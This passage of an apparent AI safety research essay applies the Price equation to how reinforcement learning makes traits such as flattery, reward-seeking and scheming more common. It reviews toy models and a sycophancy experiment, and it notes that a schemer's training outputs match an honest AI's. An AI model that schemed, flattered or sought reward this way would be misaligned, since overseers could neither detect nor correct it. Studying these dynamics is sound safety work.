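Cov(ω, s) + E[ω·Δs],

where Cov is the covariance, E is the average over the model's outputs before the update, and Δs is any change in the score of the same output. Evolutionary biologists know this as the Price equation. For example, suppose 10% of a model's answers are flattering. If an update multiplies the probability of each flattering answer by 1.18 and of every other answer by 0.98, the flattering share rises to 11.8%. This can happen without any reward for flattery if flattering answers also tend to be correct.

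In a toy model with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each, a trait that correlated positively with reward became more common, and one that correlated negatively became less common. The researchers then trained a language model with 0.5 billion parameters on arithmetic questions that included a suggested answer. They rewarded only correct answers and measured how much wrong suggestions influenced the model. The equation closely matched the measured changes. But it holds for any update, so the agreement mainly shows that their sampling was accurate. It also cannot predict which traits will become more common, because calculating ω requires the model after the update.

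Applying the equation to scheming again requires deciding what a goal is. If a goal is a property of outputs, Δs is zero and only the covariance matters. But a successful schemer gives the same outputs in training as an honest AI, so no score based on those outputs can separate them. If a goal is an internal structure, we have to score the model's activations, but a network may start to represent the same concept differently as it trains. Soubki and colleagues avoided this problem in their test of internal traits by freezing the layers that produced the activations they measured, but ordinary training doesn't freeze those layers.

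Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. The variety of training tasks may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* proposes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. In its toy model, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even when it starts very rare.

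For example, suppose a specialized habit starts out 100 times as common as a general strategy, and each update multiplies the weight of whatever succeeded by 1.2. After 100 updates in one environment where both succeed, the habit is still 100 times as common. If we split the updates evenly between two environments that need different habits, each habit gains from only 50 updates, while the general strategy gains from all 100 and ends up about 90 times as common as either habit. The general strategy gains this advantage only if what the model learns about it in one environment transfers to the other, a condition that a comment on *Physics of RL* also stresses.

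These results concern reward-seeking, which Carlsmith distinguishes from scheming because a reward-seeker wants the reward for its own sake. Still, they suggest measuring how common a strategy is at the start and how often training reinforces it. In both calculations, the strategy's spread depends on these two factors and not on how many goals could motivate it. Geodesic's *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which reinforcement learning amplifies what is already common. In Soubki and colleagues' toy model, a trait that appeared in no response could not spread. Reinforcement learning on a language model starts from weights that earlier training has shaped, so the volume of scheming solutions under random initialization may be of little use in predicting which goals it will reinforce.
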